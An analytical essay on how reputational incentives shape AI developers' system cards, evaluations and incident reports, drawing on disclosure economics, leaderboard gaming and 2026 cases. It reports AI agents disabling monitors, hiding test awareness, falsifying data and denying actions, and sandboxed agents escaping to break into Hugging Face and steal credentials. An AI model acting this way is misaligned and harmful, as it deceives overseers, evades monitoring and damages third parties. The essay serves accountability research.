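# How reputation shapes what AI developers write about the safety of their own systems, and what can make those documents independent

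## How safety documents are made, and where reputation can enter

The companies that build the most capable AI models also write most of the public record about how safe those models are. Most of that record consists of three kinds of document. A system card, which a developer publishes with a model, describes the model's capabilities, the safety tests the developer ran and the safeguards it applied. A risk report is a developer's argument, with evidence, about how likely its models are to cause serious harm. An incident report describes something an AI system did that caused or could have caused harm.

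All three are based on a raw record, which is the original evidence, such as logs, test outputs and transcripts, before anyone selects or summarises it. A transcript is the full record of one run of an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It includes the agent's actions and, where the developer kept it, its written reasoning. People outside the company rarely see the raw record and instead read what someone at the company wrote about it. The company has a reputational interest in that account, because it gains or loses by how customers, investors, regulators, staff and the public see the company. It is hard to establish how much this interest changes what the company writes, because trade secrets, security, lack of time and honest error can all leave the same gaps.

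The system card developed from the model card, which a team at Google proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A model card is a short standard document that gives a model's intended uses, its test data and its performance for different groups of people. The team acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and they doubted that standardisation could soon prevent misleading accounts of a model's results, intended or not. They wanted third-party audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards.

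### Why developers write about themselves

Developers write their own safety documents partly because outsiders could not easily do so. The people who trained a model have some idea where it is likely to fail, and they have the logs, unreleased versions and computing power needed to check. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter on AI audits from the US government's telecommunications agency, lists access to the relevant material as an advantage of self-assessment and states that companies' internal evaluations are more mature than independent ones. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, says that its members' internal teams first assess what a model can do and then how well the safeguards work. Third parties, where a firm brings them in, confirm or supplement that work.

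Almost everyone would agree that some withholding is legitimate. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for far more outside scrutiny than exists today, but they accept that many safety and security details are rightly confidential and need an expert to interpret them. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, summarises a piece by its Canadian counterpart that argues for maximum transparency but makes an exception for test sets on biological weapons or cyberattacks and for working methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. Publishing either could help attackers, and publishing a test set could also spoil the test, because the questions may end up in the next model's training data.

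Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, criticised this arrangement in a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves." NTIA says more mildly that people who evaluate their own work may be more forgiving than outsiders.

### Seven choices between a log and a sentence

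A hypothetical case shows where a developer can be lenient toward its own system. The developer tests a coding agent before release on 20 tasks, running each task 20 times, and the agent switches off a monitoring program in 12 of the 400 runs. The developer must then decide what to tell the public about this behavior.

The first choice, made before there was any finding, was what to test and log. If the team had not put a monitoring program in the test environment, or had not recorded the agent's commands, there would have been no finding to report or hide.

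Next, somebody decides which records to keep. Full transcripts take up storage and may contain confidential code, so a company might delete them after a month and keep only the scores. After that, nobody can check whether the agent was evading oversight or had mistaken the monitor for a frozen program.

The next step is curation, the choice of which records or results to pass on or publish. The people drafting the system card can't read four hundred transcripts, so a researcher sends them five, which may be the clearest, the strangest or the least embarrassing.

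The analysis leaves more room for reputation to enter than one might expect, because the same results can yield very different percentages that are both correct. Twelve runs in 400 is 3%. Suppose all twelve came from the two tasks in which the monitor slowed the agent down. Those tasks account for 40 runs, so the rate where the agent had an incentive was 30%.

The developer then chooses how to word the findings, and reputation can influence that choice. The same logs could be described as "in rare cases the agent interfered with monitoring" or as "when monitoring slowed its work, the agent switched it off in three runs out of ten."

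Redaction may then remove the description of the monitor before publication, since an attacker could use it. If the deleted passage also said that the company relies on the same monitor to watch its own internal agents, the reader won't see why the finding matters.

Last, the company decides when to publish the document. A warning that comes out six weeks after the model is mostly too late to affect who buys it.

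Each of these steps has an innocent justification and requires no one to lie. Different people may take them without ever discussing the final effect. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out more generally in *Audit Cards* that even technically rigorous evaluations can mislead when the reporting is selective or obscure. The steps are very hard for outsiders to reconstruct. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a negative finding.

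### Independent in what respect?

Bringing in an outsider addresses some of these choices and leaves others where they were. "Independent" covers at least five separate things.

| Independence of | The question | How a review can fail on this point alone |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Who writes the text and draws the conclusions? | Company staff draft the findings and the outsider signs them |
| Funding | Who pays, and who decides on the next contract? | An assessor with one large client softens a criticism |
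| Access | What may the assessor see, and who decides? | The assessor reads only transcripts that the company picked |
| Custody | Who controls the raw record, with the power to keep, alter or delete it? | The logs that would settle a dispute no longer exist |
| Publication | Who decides whether, when and in what form the findings appear? | A critical report comes out after the launch, or never |

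A university team funded by a foundation could write every word of its own report and still work from transcripts that the developer chose, under a contract that gives the developer vetting rights (the power to review a text before others see it, and to change or withhold it). The team would be independent in authorship and funding but would depend on the company for access, custody and publication.

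Contracts of this sort seem to be common. Brundage and colleagues report that developers grant non-public access through custom agreements whose terms the public seldom sees, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Their remedies for the funding problem include mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms so that a company cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. For access, they propose four assurance levels, ranging from level 1, where assessors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to level 4, where assessors could rule out material deception by the company. They judge that the best current practice reaches level 1 and that levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. If they are right, no existing outside review can rule out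 that the developer misled the reviewers. Several of them work at organisations that carry out AI assessments, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits, although they also rate current practice poorly.

Readers usually cannot tell which kinds of independence a given evaluation had. Staufer and colleagues hand-scored 20 evaluation reports that developers and outside bodies published between 2023 and 2025, rating each report's coverage of several topics from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for the scope of the evaluation, 0.35 for the assessors' access and resources, and 0.15 for how assessors were selected and paid. These scores measure what the reports disclosed, not how well the evaluations were done.

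### Reassurance, candour and alarm

Reputation presumably often pulls developers towards good news, but not always. A company about to sell a coding agent to banks has little to gain from a sentence about disabled monitors, and Staufer and colleagues point to a record of firms in other industries gaming their audits.

A company can also want a reputation for candour. One explanation in Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford notes on why firms volunteer information, is that managers publish bad news to build a reputation for being forthcoming. Later, readers who remember the unflattering results believe the flattering ones. This motive improves the public record, unless a developer admits to small faults to make its silence about a large one more convincing.

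A developer can also benefit from reporting alarming results. A report that a model finds software flaws which experts had missed warns the public, but it also advertises the product's strength to customers. This incentive is limited because regulators read the report too. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news about a firm may provoke another party into an action that harms the firm, and the firm can end up disclosing only middling values. By analogy, a developer might want its model to look powerful enough to attract investors but not quite powerful enough to fall under a licensing regime.

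The tone of a document is poor evidence of the motive behind it, and broader data do not settle the motive either. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Downloads explained under 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords, while the identity of the developer mattered a good deal. One would expect a stronger relation with downloads if developers wrote safety documentation to impress users. But counting keywords is a crude measure, and the differences between developers might themselves reflect how much each one cares about its reputation.

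### What a reader can infer from silence

If a system card contains nothing about agents tampering with monitors, should the reader assume the worst? Economists have studied this kind of question since the early 1980s, mostly in the context of managers and share prices.

In separate 1981 papers, Grossman and Milgrom showed that under ideal conditions a company's silence reveals that its evidence is bad. In a version of their argument about safety evidence, every developer has evidence whose quality is a number spread evenly between 0 (terrible) and 1 (excellent). A developer can publish its evidence or keep quiet, but it cannot falsify it. Publishing costs nothing, and readers know that the evidence exists. If everyone kept quiet, readers would assume the average, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 would benefit from publishing. Once those developers have published, the silent ones average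 0.25, so everyone between 0.25 and 0.5 wants to publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until readers correctly treat silence as a sign of the worst possible evidence.

Smith gives a short general proof. A developer stays silent only if its evidence is worse than what readers assume about silent developers. The average evidence among silent developers is therefore also worse than readers assume. Readers' assumption can be correct only if they assume that silent developers have the worst possible evidence.

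Companies do keep quiet, so one of the conditions must fail. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied managers who withhold facts that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings, so commercial secrecy could not explain their silence. He proposed that they can stay silent because readers may not know whether they have any evidence. Suppose a developer has evidence with probability *p*, and a developer without evidence cannot prove that it has none. If a developer with bad evidence stays silent, readers cannot tell it apart from one with no evidence.

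The size of the hiding place can be calculated. Call *t* the quality at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and silence. At that point its evidence is exactly as good as what readers assume about the silent. The silent consist of developers without evidence (a share 1 − *p* of all developers, with an average quality of ½) and developers hiding evidence below *t* (a share *pt*, with an average of *t*/2). Hence

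*t* = [(1 − *p*) · ½ + *pt* · *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

Multiplying out gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is

*t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*

The same algebra shows what fraction of silent developers are sitting on evidence: 1 − √(1 − *p*).

| Chance that a developer holds evidence (*p*) | It stays silent below (*t*) | Share of silent developers that are hiding something |
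|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

At *p* = 0.5, a developer whose evidence merits a rating of 0.2 withholds it, and readers rate the developer at 0.41. A developer that ran no test is also rated at 0.41, although developers in its position average 0.5, because readers can't distinguish it from those hiding poor results. As *p* rises, fewer developers hide their results, and silence becomes a stronger sign of a poor one. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal from knowing that a test took place or that a log exists, even if they never see the contents.

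The model treats *p* as fixed, but an AI developer that expects bad news can choose not to run the test. Compulsory publication might encourage this. BSA, a trade association of software companies, told NTIA that forcing firms to publish internal assessments would lead to less thorough assessments that find fewer problems. BSA has an interest in saying so because its members would have to publish, but the argument, though limited, is sound. It also suggests that a duty to publish should come with a duty to test.

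Secrecy also has benefits and drawbacks of its own, which complicates the interpretation of silence. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) extended the theory to proprietary information, roughly trade secrets, as another reason for selective disclosure. The simplest version, from Verrecchia (1983), assumes that publishing costs the firm an amount *c* and that readers know the evidence exists. On the 0-to-1 scale, the firm then stays silent when the evidence falls below 2*c*. With *c* = 0.12 the threshold is 0.24, the same as in Dye's model for *p* = 0.9 with no trade secrets, so a reader who sees only the silence cannot tell the two situations apart. Smith's rule of thumb is that disclosure costs are the more likely explanation when managers clearly have the information. By this rule, if a developer has publicly committed to running a test, silence about the result is more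 likely to reflect trade secrets or security than simple concealment. The rule does not help with an unplanned event deep in a log, because outsiders do not know the log is there.

Smith notes that managers also volunteer more bad news than such models predict. This is one reason to take the reputation for candour seriously.

### Publishing the best of many results

Readers can notice when a safety document omits a whole topic, but they can't tell when a published result was the best of several.

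Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any one version of a safety test. The developer tries ten versions, with different prompts, settings or checkpoints (saved states of the model from different points in training), and reports the best result. If the ten results are independent, the model has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of passing at least once. The reported pass would be true but nearly worthless as evidence that the model is safe. If a safe model passes each version 90% of the time, it is 4.5 times as likely as the unsafe model to pass a single test fixed in advance, but only about 1.1 times as likely to pass at least one of ten. Versions of the same test usually overlap, so in practice the unsafe model's chance of passing at least once would be between 20% and 89%.

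The best measurement of this effect concerns popularity, not safety. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model, and the resulting ranking is very influential in the industry. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) combined data on two million of these comparisons and found that some developers entered many unreleased variants under anonymous labels, saw the scores privately and published only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard leading up to the release of its Llama 4 models, and Google had ten.

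To measure how much this helped, the team entered two identical copies of one of its own models without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It wrote that any developer could test variants in advance and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, though it also promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants. It also argued that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that the simulated gain from private testing depended on a spread of scores the researchers had picked arbitrarily. Its own estimate of the gain was about 11 points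 after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive.

The operators are more convincing than the researchers on the size of the effect. The simulation is a weak basis for any estimate, and the paper gives two that do not match. Its summary of findings reports about 100 points from ten variants, while the text reports about 50 points from twenty. The operators' defence that the margins of error overlap is weaker. If two scores differ only by chance, a developer allowed to publish the higher one benefits from luck, which was the researchers' complaint. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Researchers at Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard, led the work, and the operators were defending their product. *The Leaderboard Illusion* has since appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with an abstract that attributes the 27 variants to "one provider"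 where the earlier version named Meta.

People keep voting on a released chatbot on Arena for months, so fresh votes gradually offset a lucky start. Safety documents don't get this correction. A developer typically runs its pre-release safety tests, publishes the card and moves on to the next model, so a lucky result stays in the card.

A developer can also choose which version of its model to submit for evaluation. In April 2025, the operators of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly available version to the site.

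Arena has since tightened its rules. Its policy dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires any model tested anonymously to carry a "preliminary" score after release until enough new votes come in. A developer that wants a score listed before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the entry if the two differ. Once testing of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it or suppress the score.

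Singh's team had also asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on variants, for example three at a time. Neither appears in the later text of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Developers may still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw the ones they dislike, without disclosing how many they tried. Arena's rankings now also cover behaviour more closely related to safety. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site introduced an "Alignment Index" on 8 October 2026, which ranks agents on failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have finished a task.

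## What system cards report and leave out

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers report about their models with what other people publish about the same models. It covers 186 reports that developers issued at a model's release, such as system cards, technical papers and blog posts, and 183 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scores each document from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as toxic language, uneven performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of the people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 means the document reported no evaluation, 1 means a vague mention, 2 means a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 means enough detail to put the result in context. Developers' release reports averaged 0.72 and outsiders' work averaged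 2.62.

Part of this gap comes from how the team gathered its sources. It found outside papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, so a paper with nothing on privacy would rarely have entered the sample under privacy, while a release report that skipped privacy scored zero. The team rated only how much the documents disclosed, not the quality of the evaluations.

Changes within a single company are better evidence, because they show what the company was once able to report. Meta scored 3 on bias for its early OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but 1 for Llama 4. Google is a clearer example. It scored 2 on environmental impact for Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, its small open models of 2024, so it evidently knew how to measure and publish such figures. Yet it scored 0 for every version of Gemini, its flagship, from 2023 to 2025. A flagship's energy use could help a competitor estimate how much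 computing power went into training it, so the wish to protect a trade secret would explain the pattern about as well as the wish to avoid embarrassment.

The team also interviewed people who work for developers, and some of them explicitly cited reputation. One said of environmental reporting that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything." Another said their company downplays bias in the current political climate. Reputation seems to have increased reporting on sensitive content, the topic that both developers and outsiders reported on most consistently. One interviewee said that companies worried about reputational harm concentrate on toxic output because it fits the way they already manage risk.

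These remarks are anonymous and come from a small sample, and other interviewees gave more ordinary reasons. Some lacked research staff or a usable method. One non-profit developer can't work out its emissions because it rents its computers from providers that won't disclose where their data centres are. Economic models of disclosure predict that readers can infer more from a company's silence when they know it has the evidence, which this developer did not.

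The study has little bearing on the parts of a system card about catastrophic risk. Its scores exclude assessments by bodies such as METR and UK AISI, because those assessments mostly concern subjects outside the seven it covers, such as biological weapons.

### Two indices and their disagreement

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to how people use their models. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

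Part of the fall comes from changes in how the index was compiled, rather than from growing secrecy. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the team added indicators and made several existing ones stricter. The team also had to collect the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic, whereas in 2024 every company had submitted its own report. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. Some companies did stop publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

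The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the sample (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all landed in the middle of the transparency ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, concern for their reputation leads them to disclose enough to avoid bad publicity, but not much more. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Those customers may ask for documentation before they sign a contract, which would make transparency an ordinary product feature.

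No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so readers can't tell whether a model was trained on the questions.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on what they do as well as what they disclose. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded the companies, each in the areas they knew. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", so it is deliberately using companies' concern for their reputation, which might distort their safety documents, to improve those documents.

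The reviewers identified three omissions that nearly all the companies share. No company had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model increases people's ability to do harm, on the flagship model under review. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. And companies reveal little about the risks of models they use internally. In the first two cases, the companies mostly failed to do the work rather than to report it. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often cannot separate poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful, so a company with a detailed but misleading card could outscore one with a less detailed but honest card.

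The index also reflects the institute's own views, so a company may get a low grade partly because it disagrees with the institute. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another records whether the company answered the institute's survey.

All three projects assessed the five companies below, which also have a transparency score for 2024:

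| Company | Detail on social impacts, releases up to 2025 (0 to 3) | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 | Safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.51 | −5 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | −14 | C |
| Google | 1.17 | −6 | C |
| Meta | 1.18 | −29 | D+ |
| Mistral | 0.32 | −37 | F |

The order of the first four companies in the first column is reversed in the last. This is partly because Meta's average includes its early releases, for which it disclosed more. But the subjects differ too. Anthropic writes a great deal about sabotage and deception and has published almost nothing on emissions or labour. A company can be unusually open about the risks it wants people to associate with it and quiet about others, and a single "transparency" score would hide this. The pattern is equally consistent with a company managing its image and with one that sincerely thinks sabotage matters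 more than emissions.

Of the things system cards leave out, internal use is where the case for disclosure conflicts most directly with developers' concern for their reputation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that developers should answer about the models they use for their own research. These include how long the models work without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to get the model to fool the systems that monitor it. The paper proposes that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. It acknowledges that this cannot fully remove a developer's worry that an answer will harm its reputation. The public would also still have to rely on a summary worded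 by the developer.

### Three cards of 2026

In 2025, critics usually complained that system cards were late or missing. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, and xAI released Grok 4 in July but published its card in August. California has since passed a law requiring large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and critics now focus more on what the cards contain. In the 2026 index, one reviewer complained of "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including a lack of data on whether its models can do AI research.

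Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a long document can disclose a lot and still be hard to interpret. According to its abstract, the card covers tests of safeguards, dangerous capabilities and alignment, including whether the model can sabotage work and whether it recognises that it is being tested (Anthropic, 2026). This last ability, called evaluation awareness, matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

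Anthropic had also given a checkpoint of the model to Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that specialises in scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. Apollo's web page *A Science of Scheming* lists its contributions to system cards, with a line or two of findings for each. The entry for this card reads "We declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6" and gives no reason. A reader might suspect a dispute over access, too little time or an attempt to suppress a finding.

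The card itself was more informative, at least as summarised in *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. By that account, Apollo could not produce meaningful results because the model's evaluation awareness was too high. This is more worrying for anyone relying on the tests than the word "declined", because it means the tests failed, not just that the assessor made a decision. Anthropic, which had a reputation to protect, therefore told the public more than Apollo did on its own page. The post criticises Anthropic for treating as a procedural footnote what should have been an alarm. That is a fair criticism of emphasis, since a developer can disclose a fact in full and still place it where few people will notice.

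Anthropic also qualified one of its good results. The model scored better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on a measure of how often it says that it is being tested. In a passage of the card quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, Anthropic warns that this result is confounded, because further analysis inside and outside the company suggested that the model can often recognise a test without saying so. A company interested only in looking good would have printed the score and left out the warning. The warning also weakens the card's other reassuring results, because the model may have behaved well in those tests because it recognised them.

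The evidence on autonomy is weaker than the document's length suggests. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that the model achieved a 427-fold speedup on one task, above the threshold of 100, with an experimental scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). Because the formal tests could no longer rule out dangerous autonomy, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff and on qualitative impressions. It acknowledged being in a "gray zone" and expected the problem to get worse with later models. Anthropic was candid about this, but the decision rested on the opinions of its employees rather than on a test that an outsider could repeat. Concern for reputation can influence a survey more easily than a speed measurement, through the choice of respondents and questions.

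Apollo Research's reassurances about OpenAI's models have become much weaker. In November and December 2025, it judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2 were probably not capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. For GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, its summaries report no evidence of substantially higher risk than in the models it used for comparison. If each of ten successive models were 10% riskier than the one before, each increase might be too small to count as substantial, but the last model would be 2.6 times as risky as the original model.

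There is an innocent explanation for the change, though a developer's wish to reassure readers could also explain it. In February 2026, Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored nearly perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research and outperformed the human comparison group. After that, an honest assessor might no longer be able to write that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm, and the evidence may support only a comparison with earlier models.

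The third example is Meta's Muse Spark. Apollo's headline finding, from May 2026, was that the model had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had ever observed. This finding doesn't obviously help Meta with customers or regulators. It is also unclear why Apollo reported results for Muse Spark when, three months earlier, it had reportedly given no assessment of Opus 4.6 because of high awareness. Apollo may have had more time with Muse Spark or better methods, or it may have decided that the awareness was itself worth reporting. Readers can't tell from Apollo's one-line summaries, nor can they tell how far to trust the results of its other tests on Muse Spark, which covered sabotage and attempts to escape oversight.

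### Alarming findings as marketing

Sceptics can attribute all this candour to advertising, since an alarming finding also shows that the product is powerful. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a related accusation in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model for espionage. He said that people were using dubious studies to frighten everyone so that regulation would eliminate open models. Meta released open models and competed with Anthropic, so he had an interest too. The more common accusation is that developers want to win customers and investors, rather than favourable laws as LeCun alleged.

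The commercial version has some support in how companies announce dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute, citing Anthropic's own publication, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. The cost matters to anyone estimating the threat, since cheap attacks will be more common, but a security company would also want to know it before buying.

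Yet the same episode shows that alarming findings can hurt the company that publishes them. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension, citing national security. How much Anthropic's own warnings contributed to the order is unclear. But a company that publishes such findings for publicity is taking a large risk with its revenue.

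If developers publish alarming findings to impress customers, as the marketing theory holds, those findings should mostly concern power, such as skill at hacking or research, and seldom unreliability, which no customer wants. Apollo Research's findings for OpenAI's system cards include both kinds. GPT-5.3-Codex's near-perfect sabotage scores could impress a buyer. But Apollo also found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished tasks and denied what it had done, which seems unlikely to attract customers. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had completed their testing only after a period of broad internal use, which has no marketing value. Marketing may well affect which alarming results developers emphasize, but it explains only some of their decisions to publish such results.

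Reassuring claims about safety can also be marketing. One of the index's reviewers accused companies of "safety-washing", meaning that they promote a product as safer than its competitors when the products differ only marginally on the largest risks.

### What better reporting forms would expose

Because motive is hard to establish, some researchers have tried to make selective reporting easier to see by standardising the information reported about each evaluation. Staufer and colleagues propose an audit card, a form that would accompany an evaluation or become part of a system card. It would record who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators would also have to justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

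The access field should help readers judge how strong the evidence is for a reassuring statement. "Outside experts found no serious problem" is stronger evidence if the experts had two months and a version of the model without safeguards than if they had three days and the public product. The field for what was tested also matters, because Apollo's entries often refer to an early snapshot or a near-final checkpoint, which may differ from the model that people use. Audit cards would therefore state when a result stops applying, for instance after substantial further training.

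Evaluators leave the conflicts-of-interest field blank more often than any other. Of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored, only three included any information about how the evaluators were selected and paid, and all three were developers' own papers. The seven reports by outside bodies (Apollo, METR and UK AISI) scored zero. This doesn't show that these bodies had conflicts of interest, but they can hardly expect developers to be more open about money than they are themselves. A completed field would show, say, that a developer had paid the same evaluator for five cards in a row. It would not necessarily show that the developer had approached and dropped another evaluator. Apollo, for example, lists no Anthropic card after Opus 4.6, and a form that explains why a developer chose its current evaluators would not explain why an earlier one is absent.

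*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the published scores instead. Its public database gathers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard tests) and attaches four signals to them. The first flags missing settings needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the limit on answer length. The second measures how complete the documentation is. The third records whether the developer, an outsider or both together produced the result, along with the benchmark's known risks. The fourth compares results for the same model and flags differences in method.

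For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting was missing. Where the team could pair a developer's report with an outsider's, developers had supplied none of these settings and outsiders had supplied 16.6% of them. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Among the measurements that several organisations had reported, just over half differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. These differences suggest that many single-source results would be different if somebody else ran the test. They don't necessarily mean that developers inflate their scores, because a different prompt can raise or lower a result.

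Neither form deals well with runs that nobody reports. *Evaluation Cards* includes pilot runs and advance commitments in its broader framework, but Reuel and colleagues left them out of the database because they rarely leave a published trace. They assign them to preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they run the test. The fields and the kinds of selection they would reveal fit together roughly as follows:

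| Field | Selection it would expose | Selection it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | A favourable conclusion from a short or restricted test | Which transcripts the developer picked, if the card records only that it supplied some |
| Selection and payment of evaluators | Repeated payments to the same evaluator | Evaluators whom the developer considered and rejected |
| Version tested | Results from a model that differs from the released one | Other versions that did worse |
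| Prompts and settings | A setup that favours the model | Other setups that the developer tried first |
| Source of each score | A claim that only the developer has reported | Errors that the developer and the outsider share |
| Preregistered plan and count of runs | The best of many attempts | Runs that the developer keeps off the register |

The item in the last row would help most to prevent developers from publishing only the best of many results. In the earlier example of ten attempts at a safety test, a full report would show about two passes for the unsafe model and nine for the safe one, and hardly any reader would confuse them. But full reporting is hard to enforce. A developer that ran 30 attempts could register ten of them after seeing the results, and only someone with access to the original logs and their dates could tell.

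## How companies reported their own agents' break-ins in 2026

Concern for reputation should be easier to spot in incident reports than in system cards, which mostly cover tests the developer planned. Incident reports cover events that the developer did not plan and wishes had never happened. Several developers had to write such reports in 2026 after their agents broke into other people's computers. In the best-documented case, the victim and two outside research groups also published accounts, which readers can compare with the developer's.

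In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof of success. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in its public products and ran the agents in separate sandboxes, which were meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The agents nevertheless left messages for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and took credentials, private code and some private data. According to OpenAI's technical report, an unreleased research model did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, did the rest. OpenAI describes the attack as unintended.

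### Six accounts in six weeks

Hugging Face, the victim, published first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had entered part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events and contacted law enforcement. It was still investigating whether the intruder had reached customers' data, and it did not know which model was responsible. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards had been defeated or an open model without safeguards, but both guesses were wrong.

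Hugging Face had its own reputation to protect. It called the set of datasets "limited", and it advised defenders to keep a capable model that they can run themselves, because commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack. That may well be good advice, but it was also good publicity for a company whose business is hosting open models.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) admitted that its own models were behind the attack, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". It did not say when the attack took place or how many agents were involved, and it gave no hint of earlier trouble. It also wrote, misleadingly, that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", right after describing how a model had found a way into Hugging Face's servers. A reader would conclude that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking Hugging Face. In fact, OpenAI had noticed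 suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face went public.

Pressure for more detail grew quickly. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted, among others, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

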